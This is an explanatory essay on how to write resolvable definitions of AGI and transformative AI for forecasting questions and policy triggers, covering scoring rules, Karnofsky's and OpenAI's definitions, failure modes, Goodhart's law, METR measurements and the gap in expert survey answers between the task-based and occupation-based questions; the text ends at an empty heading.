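# Writing resolvable definitions of transformative AI for forecasts and policy triggers

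## What it means for a definition of transformative AI to be resolvable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Neither term has a definition that everyone accepts, but people still rely on both. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on the arrival of such AI. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft attached contractual terms to AGI. Regulators and company safety teams tie duties to levels of AI ability that they hope to recognize. In each case, someone must eventually decide whether the specified AI or level of ability has arrived.

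A definition is resolvable if informed people who see the same evidence would agree on the answer. Everyday talk about AGI does not meet that standard. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with its model GPT-6 Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked people who have worked on the idea for years about this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data and use far less computing power. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, has used Astra and finds that it speeds up work he could do anyway but lacks a creative spark. The three disagree about what the word requires, though they seem to agree on most of what current systems can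 do.

### How a forecasting question works

On a forecasting platform, people state probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is clear. Metaculus, which hosts several public forecasts of AGI, likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract that fixes what forecasters are predicting and how the site will judge their predictions. Each question has a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolver, who must be a site administrator. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, an author should name a reliable published source for the answer, give a fallback in case that source disappears, and think through edge cases. The site normally rejects a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

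Most forecasting questions resolve to yes, no, a number or a date. Administrators leave the rest unscored, marking them "ambiguous" when they cannot establish what happened, or "annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.

The scoring itself explains why wording matters so much. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts from the logarithmic score: a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred receives $\ln p$, which is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and minus infinity for having ruled it out. Suppose the forecaster's real belief in a "yes" is $q$. The score to expect from stating $p$ is then

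$$q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and this is highest when $p = q$. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects about −0.61; the same person saying 95% expects about −0.93. Honesty pays. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the same reason for using the Brier score, a measure based on squared errors, in the forecasting tournaments he helped to run.

But the rule rewards forecasters for honestly predicting what the resolver will decide. A forecaster might give AGI by 2030 an 80% chance on a loose reading of the criteria and a 20% chance on a strict one. If they think the resolver is equally likely to adopt either reading, they should forecast 50%. A second forecaster with the same views about AI, but 90% sure that the resolver will adopt the loose reading, should forecast 74%, a difference due entirely to their expectations about the resolver.

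Even bets on much simpler subjects can be hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear who had won because the terms did not define "regularly" selling or what counted as a restaurant. An arbiter had to settle the dispute by adding the missing detail.

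### How a trigger works

A trigger has a condition, a judge and a consequence. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form for AI safety: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose one.

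The parties need not agree on a forecast, which is part of the appeal. Someone who expects capability X next year also expects the protections soon, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, expects the rule to require little more than regular testing. The bargain works only if both would recognize X when it arrived, which is difficult. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, the experiment that would settle the matter is often too slow or too dangerous to run, so developers use easier tests as proxies. A model can fail such a test because the testers did not prompt it well or give it the right tools, and it can pass because it memorized similar problems. A judge therefore can't determine from the test score alone whether the condition holds, so some developers act when results suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof.

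### Two source definitions

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also uses this definition in a trigger. If another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gave the example of a project that is more likely than not to succeed within two years. Applying that condition requires a forecast. Someone would have to decide what counts as success and then estimate its probability, and the Charter does not name anyone to do either. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in the principles the company issued this year, although OpenAI's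 *Our principles* still refers to "other AGI efforts".

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted a term for impact and cared less about resemblance to the human mind. His first definition covers any AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. Because this left a great deal to judgment, he added a second, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

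- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, over 50% of total world wages, or both.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

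Karnofsky called even this version "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. He meant it partly to help readers imagine how they would decide for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. That is a reasonable aim for a grantmaker explaining its priorities, but it is much easier to achieve than agreement among strangers. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the first definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show the size of change he meant. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

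The first definition also leaves the arrival date of transformative AI ambiguous. If a system released in 2030 sets off a transition that becomes visible in 2045, a forecaster could defend either year.

### Families of definition, and the stage each one picks out

Most attempts to do better fall into three families. Economic-substitution definitions require AI to replace human labour or to change growth, employment or employers' choices. A common example, mentioned in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), is AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. Task-coverage definitions require AI that can do a stated share of human tasks or jobs to a stated standard, as in Karnofsky's test of half the world's wages. Benchmark definitions require a score on a named test or set of tests. The same report describes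 one that rates systems on ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-5 scored 57%.

Under a fourth route, declaration, AGI has arrived when a named party says so, and no measurement is involved. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling journalists at the launch of Astra, "Welcome to the AGI era."

The Charter's sentence is a task-coverage definition, despite the word "economically", because a system could outperform people at most valuable work inside its developer's offices while no employer used it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often run together. First, a capability exists, probably within the company that built it. Then organizations deploy it in widely used products or ordinary workflows. Later, society begins to change measurably in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.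 Benchmark and task-coverage definitions mostly concern the first stage. Economic-substitution definitions concern the second or third, depending on whether the evidence is an employer's decision or a national growth rate.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gap between stages has been long in the past. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Survey answers show how much forecasters could misunderstand one another. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

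Definitions do not account for all of the disagreement about timing. According to the same report, people who share training, employer, data and definition still reach very different conclusions. A shared definition lets them find out who was right. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

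### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a test for vague wording, which Ronald Howard set out in 1988. It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but has no judgment. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. Metaculus, which credits the test to Tetlock, expects its question writers to apply it and lists questions that do not clearly pass. One is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. It is unclear how anyone would tell one type of AI goal from another.

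Almost every word of the Charter's definition is too vague to resolve. The clairvoyant knows how often people will step in to correct each AI system, but not how few corrections make a system "highly autonomous". An agent that works for a week on a goal set by its manager, stopping twice to ask a question, might or might not count. On a stricter reading, which Sarma and colleagues list as a separate definition of AGI, the system must also set goals of its own. "Systems" is also vague, since it could mean one program that does everything or a thousand specialized programs that together do everything.

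A definition that uses "outperform" needs to specify who the system is compared with and how performance is measured. The comparison could be with a typical worker, a trained professional or the best person alive, working with or without AI tools. The measure could be quality, speed, cost or reliability. Goertzel's verdict on Astra shows why the choice of measure matters, since a system that only does faster what he can do himself outperforms him on speed but not on quality.

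A definition that requires AI to be able to do "most" human work is ambiguous, because work can be measured by jobs or by wages. Suppose AI can do the jobs of 60% of the world's workers, and those workers earn 35% of the world's wages. AI can then do more than half of human work measured by jobs, but well under half measured by wages. The threshold is also unclear, because many people use "most" to mean nearly all rather than more than half.

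"Economically valuable work" may or may not include physical labour, or unpaid work such as raising children. A less obvious ambiguity is which year's work counts. When AI does a task cheaply, the task's price tends to fall, and so does its share of economic value. If the list of valuable work is continually updated, tasks drop off it as AI masters them and people move to what remains, so the threshold can become harder to reach as AI improves. Karnofsky avoided this by fixing the list at the jobs of 2016.

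These choices multiply. With three possible opponents, three ways of counting (jobs, wages or tasks), physical work included or excluded, a fixed or changing list, and one system or many, the same sentence can fairly describe 72 different events. That count leaves out the question of how autonomous a system must be to qualify as "highly" autonomous.

A definition can be precisely worded and still not be resolvable. Karnofsky's wage test specifies a share, a year and a rough cost, but it depends on what AI systems are "capable of" doing. If nobody ever tries a system on a particular job, there will be no record of how it would have performed, and even the clairvoyant could not resolve the question. A definition based on capability therefore needs a named test. Ordinary resolvers can't see unpublished facts, so they also need a source to consult and someone with the authority to decide.

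Metaculus recommends replacing a question about an event too broad to resolve with several narrower ones. Its example is the decline of the United States, which becomes separate questions about the country's GDP ranking, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. AGI can be divided in the same way, into questions about test scores, specific jobs, wages and growth. The answers may well arrive years apart, and if a contract or law uses only the term "AGI", whoever has to apply it has no way to choose among them.

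## How definitions fail, and why a trigger needs more than a forecast does

Narrow conditions are easier to resolve than a question about "AGI", but they can produce the wrong answer or one of little use. The AI Forecasting Dictionary, a shared glossary for people who write forecasting questions about AI, lists six such failures in *Best practices for question writing*. A forecaster who runs into one of them loses some points, but a government that has tied a duty to the same wording may act when the event it was concerned about hasn't happened, or fail to act when it has.

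### Six ways a question can fail

Ambiguity is the most familiar failure. The Dictionary gives "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge" as examples, the latter meaning facts that programmers write into a system so that it doesn't have to learn them. Engineers who train a game-playing program in a simulator with realistic gravity have arguably given it some physics, and two resolvers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as hardcoded knowledge.

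A question is underspecified if its author has overlooked a possible outcome, even when all its terms are clear. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. An article then reports that the software is better in a few domains and worse in most others. The criteria don't cover this case. Definitions of AGI are prone to the same problem because AI's abilities vary so much across domains. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

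A resolution is spurious when an event satisfies the question's wording but has nothing to do with what the author meant. The Dictionary gives the example of a question about whether any government will nationalize an AI lab. The United States takes over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, and the question resolves "yes" because Ford owns a self-driving research division. If a treaty or an investment contract used the same condition, the takeover would be a false trigger.

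Trivial pathways are harder to notice, because the question looks like one about AI progress. One of the Dictionary's examples is a forecast of when a program with no hardcoded knowledge would first play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. The game is difficult for interesting reasons, such as the need to simulate physics. But few researchers were entering the annual competition, and performance had declined over the years, so the date depended mainly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. Similarly, a forecast of how efficiently the best program would learn the game Dota 2 amounted to a forecast of whether OpenAI would build another one.

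A trigger that depends on someone running a test can fail to fire because nobody ran it, and a developer who would rather not be bound has a reason not to run it. The definition can allow another way to resolve "yes", for instance if a panel judges that a competent lab would very probably pass if it tried. The trigger then relies on the panel's judgment instead of on someone choosing to run the test.

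Many definitions contain numbers that the author could have set differently. Another page of the Dictionary, *Open Problems*, takes a sample definition of high-level machine intelligence from Open Philanthropy. A computer system must outperform the median employee in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The page suggests writing this as a function, HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), as a reminder that the numbers are choices. At 10,000 times the cost, a system could qualify by replacing a $50,000 employee for $500 million a year, which no employer would pay. Requiring 100% of jobs rather than 99.999% could delay the date by many years if some obscure craft turned out to be hard to automate.

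A badly chosen number can also make the answer obvious in advance. The Dictionary's example is whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020, which is more than the whole world economy produced that year. With AI, even reasonable numbers become outdated quickly. A forecaster at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published predictions for 2026 on January 14 of that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written the following month, the forecaster found the software engineering predictions much too conservative.

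The last failure concerns incentives. If a question asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030, forecasters can collect a score only if the answer is "no". Under the logarithmic rule, someone who believes that extinction has probability $q$ but states $p$ expects

$$(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

because the other term pays out to nobody. This is highest at $p = 0$ whatever $q$ is, so a forecaster who cares only about points should enter the lowest number that the site allows.

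### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This applies even to well-written criteria, because people who care about the outcome can change the evidence. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket once bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Rethink Priorities recounts that someone joined his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more. AI developers have subtler methods. According to Sarma and colleagues, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different version.

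Most forecasting questions are fairly safe from gaming because little depends on how they resolve. A trigger in a contract or law gives people a reason to meet the criteria without the underlying event, or to avoid meeting them when it happens. The criteria may have tracked the event well for years, but nobody had such a reason then.

A proposal from November 2026 shows how this could happen without any cheating. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on the later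 training, which uses reinforcement learning, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its models more capable.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated such gains for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a composite index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The data come from a period without a cap. Under a cap, developers would presumably put more effort into other improvements, in which case 52% is too low.

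### The letter and the spirit

No author can foresee every case, so someone has to decide what happens when a definition's wording conflicts with its intention. Traders on the betting site Tradesports once wagered on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department would not confirm it, because it treated such details as intelligence matters. Rethink Priorities reports that the site resolved the question as "no". A trigger could fail in the same way if it depends on a company confirming what its unreleased model can do.

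Manheim, in *Systematizing Epistemics*, compares the choice between rules and principles to one in accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, while the international system relies more on general principles such as good faith and consistency. Rules suit people who don't trust the decision-maker or who need to know the result in advance, which is why police prefer a speed limit to a ban on "unsafe" driving. But rules are also fragile, and a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could easily become a forecast of how fast laboratories produced tests. Manheim argues that forecasters tend to want strict rules, while the people who read the forecasts want questions resolved as they were intended, and that platforms have mostly served the forecasters.

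A commenter on the post objected that the harm from uncertain resolutions outweighs the benefit of resolving some questions more faithfully. They had become much less comfortable with Polymarket after it, in their view, changed its criteria for a US election market. Manheim replied with a narrower position, that intent should settle the matter only where the wording is ambiguous. The commenter answered that people disagree about what is clear, and doubted that the approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people.

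That objection is strong, but it also applies to strict wording, because someone still has to decide whether a strict rule covers an odd case. Manheim's example is a gun bill, H.R.2280. A question about whether the Senate will pass that bill is perfectly clear, but it resolves "no" if the same provisions become law under another number. A question about whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280" is closer to what readers want to know but harder to judge. Someone writing an AI question faces the same choice between a score on a named test and a score on "a test of similar difficulty". The second option still makes sense after the named test has leaked into training data.

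How strict a trigger's criteria should be depends on who decides whether they have been met. Manheim recommends naming the final decision-maker beforehand. A company judging a condition that binds itself could appeal to the spirit of the wording to excuse itself, so strict criteria are safer. An independent panel has less reason to bend the wording, and can use the stated intention to reject a result like the nationalization of Ford. Contracts and policies should therefore state their purpose next to their criteria, and have someone with no stake in the answer decide unclear cases.

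### Definitions with several conditions

Authors often try to exclude false positives by requiring several things at once. Some of Metaculus's criteria for AGI include a robotics test, for instance, so that a system that is good only with text cannot qualify. If $T_1, \dots, T_n$ are the dates on which AI first satisfies each condition, and it keeps satisfying them, the whole definition holds from

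$$T = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n).$$

The slowest condition alone fixes the date, and it may be the one that readers care about least.

The probability of meeting a definition also falls quickly as conditions are added. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80% chance of holding by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6%, so someone who expects each condition to be met around 2030 should expect the full definition to be met much later. Real conditions are rarely independent, since the same advances in AI help with all of them. At 80% each, the joint probability could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if they all hold or fail together. A forecaster has to estimate how the conditions depend on each other as well as the chance of each one.

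By contrast, a definition is more likely to be met if AI can satisfy it in any of several ways. Karnofsky's second definition of transformative AI has three routes. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of AI satisfying at least one would be 49%. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting platforms' AGI dates are probably too early compared with surveys, because concrete criteria cover less than the broad idea and so are easier to achieve. Requiring many conditions pushes the date later. Nobody can tell from the number of conditions alone whether a question will resolve before or after the event it stands for.

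Each condition added to a trigger makes it less likely to fire falsely but more likely to fire late or never. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, requiring that the model also be able to assemble furniture only delays the trigger.

### A good forecast can make a bad trigger

Suppose there is a 40% chance that some event, such as the arrival of transformative AI by a certain year, really occurs. The resolution criteria are decent but imperfect. They hold in 60% of the cases where the event occurs and in 20% of the cases where it does not. In 100 cases, one would expect:

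| | Criteria hold | Criteria do not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Event does not occur | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

An honest forecaster who understands the criteria gives the question a 36% chance of resolving yes. A reader who takes that as the probability of the event is off by only four percentage points, because the 16 misses and the 12 false alarms nearly cancel out.

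The two kinds of error do not cancel for someone who has to act on the result. A trigger built on these criteria fires in 36 cases, and in 12 of them, or one in three, the event has not occurred. It does not fire in the other 64 cases, but the event has occurred in 16 of them, or 25%.

Whether such a trigger is still worth having depends on what the two errors cost. Let $F$ be the cost of a false trigger and $M$ the cost of a missed one, each compared with having made the right decision, and let $p$ be the probability of the event given everything known at the time. Acting carries an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and not acting one of $pM$. Acting is therefore the better choice when

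$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If needless safeguards would cost $1 billion and missing safeguards $9 billion, a developer should act at any probability above 10%.

In the example, $p$ is two-thirds when the trigger fires, so acting makes sense only if a false trigger is less than twice as bad as a missed one. When the trigger doesn't fire, $p$ is a quarter, and waiting makes sense only if a false trigger is more than a third as bad as a missed one. Outside that range, the trigger should not affect the decision. If missing the event would be ten times as bad as installing needless safeguards, the developer should install them without waiting for the trigger.

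People who argue for early precautions often assume that the costs are at least that lopsided. Sarma and colleagues describe their argument that an unprepared government could face dangerous capabilities without safeguards, while one that prepared too soon would at worst have paid early for useful expertise. They also describe the counterargument that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source work and defensive uses of AI, and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never takes place. A large enough imagined catastrophe can also justify any precaution. The two sides disagree mostly about $F$, the harder of the two costs to see, and better resolution criteria would not settle that disagreement.

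The example also assumes that nobody is trying to influence the result. Suppose the developer bound by the trigger lowers the chance that the criteria hold when the event occurs from 60% to 30%. Half of all firings are then false, and when the trigger doesn't fire, there is still a 37% chance that the event has happened. If instead someone who benefits from the trigger firing raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 50%, most firings are false.

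### Five tests, and two proposed triggers

A definition that is going to trigger a commitment should pass five tests:

- **Clarity.** The condition is resolvable.
- **Validity.** The condition usually holds when the event occurs and usually does not when the event is absent.
- **Lead time.** The trigger fires early enough for the response to take effect before the harm or change.
- **Resistance to gaming.** People with a stake in the answer cannot cheaply alter it without altering the underlying facts.
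- **A judge with access.** A named person or body can see the necessary evidence in time and has the authority to decide.

A forecasting question has to meet fewer requirements than a policy trigger. It can resolve months after the event, once the evidence is public, and the forecasters who were right will still get credit.

Different policy responses need different lead times. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design pathogens is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but only if governments have already built unemployment insurance and retraining programmes, which takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

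The same report gives two examples of a concrete trigger. One would fire when AI systems can autonomously complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks, the other when AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. In either case, policymakers would revise any plans that assume AGI is far off. Elsewhere the report warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" with automatic consequences. It notes that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years, without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. That history is weaker evidence against trip wires than it looks, because governments that had made no commitments in advance would have behaved the same way. The report's two positions are compatible, because a review of assumptions takes little effort. Under the cost rule, even a noisy signal justifies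 such a review, while closing a data centre would need a much better signal.

When RAND proposed the software trigger in early 2026, no test existed to settle whether it had been met. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. In the original measurements, horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, they would grow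 eightfold in a year.

So the trigger may soon fire, but its wording leaves room for argument about when. "Multiweek" could refer to the time a person would need or the time the AI spends running. "Complete" could mean succeeding half the time or nearly always, and METR does not try to measure 99% reliability, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The word could also mean passing automatic checks or satisfying a human reviewer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

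The trigger can also overstate AI's general ability, because software is unusually easy to check automatically and training has brought some of its largest gains there. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. An AI could finish a month-long programming project and still be poor at deciding which project is worth doing. The trigger is therefore better evidence that AI research is about to speed up than that AI can do most human work.

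The research trigger is closer to what its drafters are worried about, since AI that improves AI could shorten every other timeline. But its wording leaves unclear whether the 50% is a share of tasks, researchers' hours, spending or lines of code, and "substantially automated" needs its own threshold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside companies. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Those measures could cross 50% in different years. Counts of AI-written code would also be easy to manipulate, because a company can have its agents write more or less code without changing how much research they do.

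The best evidence so far comes from METR, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. To apply the trigger, this speedup has to be converted into the share of the work that AI does. A crude conversion assumes that AI does a share $s$ of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before, which makes research $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. A doubling then corresponds to a share of exactly 50%, and the interval runs from 23% to 67%. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, an evaluator with unusual access could not have determined whether the trigger had fired.

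Outsiders are in a worse position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. A forecasting platform could not resolve the question from what remains, and a regulator could resolve it only with a legal right to the full evidence.

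People reconsidered their assumptions despite this. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who models how AI might accelerate its own development, described a strong shift toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, and a more moderate one toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He wrote this a week after METR published its report, without first establishing whether AI did 45% or 55% of the research. The 50% threshold adds little for an analyst who reads such reports anyway. It would matter more to an agency that had promised to act once it was crossed, and that agency would first have to decide what to count.

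## Surveys: how wording moves expert forecasts

Anyone who asks experts for a forecast must also define the event they are forecasting. One large survey asked randomly chosen groups of researchers to forecast human-level AI under one of two very similar definitions, and the forecasts for the two definitions were 69 years apart.

### Every task, or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They wrote to everyone they could reach, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Of these respondents, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and 774 answered one about "full automation of labor" (FAOL).

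HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can carry out the whole occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

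Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. FAOL reached the same probabilities in 2037 and 2116. A similar gap appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, and again in 2022.

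| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast date by about five times as much.

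The gap is puzzling because FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, that includes every task in every occupation. FAOL could come earlier, since people do some tasks that belong to no occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who expect a disruption might give later dates for FAOL. The effect would have to be enormous, though. In one version of the survey, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

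$$P(\text{FAOL within 50 years}) \ge P(\text{no disruption}) \times P(\text{HLMI within 40 years} \mid \text{no disruption}).$$

With these numbers, a typical respondent would have to think a major disruption of science at least 80% likely, which seems too pessimistic for this to be the main explanation.

The other difference is what respondents read beforehand. Before the FAOL question, the survey asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated. These questions made people think about occupations that will be slow to automate, and the slowest one determines the date of FAOL. The hardest task determines the date of HLMI in the same way, but nothing made the HLMI group think about it. This explanation seems more plausible, and a future survey could test it by asking half of the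 respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

In their preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents might also have misread the questions, thinking of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Respondents' answers about which occupation would be automated last give this little support. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, and no manual trade was among the five most common categories.

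Or respondents may have thought that FAOL required employers to adopt the technology, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND report, writing that FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If policy analysts can misread the definition even with the paper to consult, some survey respondents probably did too.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pooled the answers. With this and a different method of averaging, the 50% date was 2073. Adamczewski pooled the answers because people choose the number they like when a survey offers two headline numbers. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave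 both.

A single number prevents that kind of selection, but it's hard to say what event the 2073 forecast is about. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large group of FAOL respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. The two groups may have disagreed about AI or had different events in mind.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also varied the form of its questions. Half of the respondents had to name the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and had to give a probability for each. Adamczewski published the median answers before any curve-fitting:

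| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year typically gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the even-odds date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts.

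Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At those rates, the median time to reach human-level performance was 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for FAOL. But the calculation does not account for any acceleration, and human-level performance in one area requires much less than HLMI.

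A result like this shows how people will read a definition. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), on the survey's methods, describes an easier way to find out. The researchers had test respondents explain aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. Someone drafting a contract or a statute could test a definition the same way.

Surveys can't show whether a definition would resolve cleanly, because nobody scores the answers or has to decide whether machines can now do "every task". A thousand researchers could all answer 2047 and still disagree in 2047 about whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had arrived. Respondents may also not notice how much their current forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues found that 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Yet when asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years,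 15% of respondents said 10% or less and another 15% said 95% or more.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of another group, roughly junior AI professionals, expected HLMI by 2030.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

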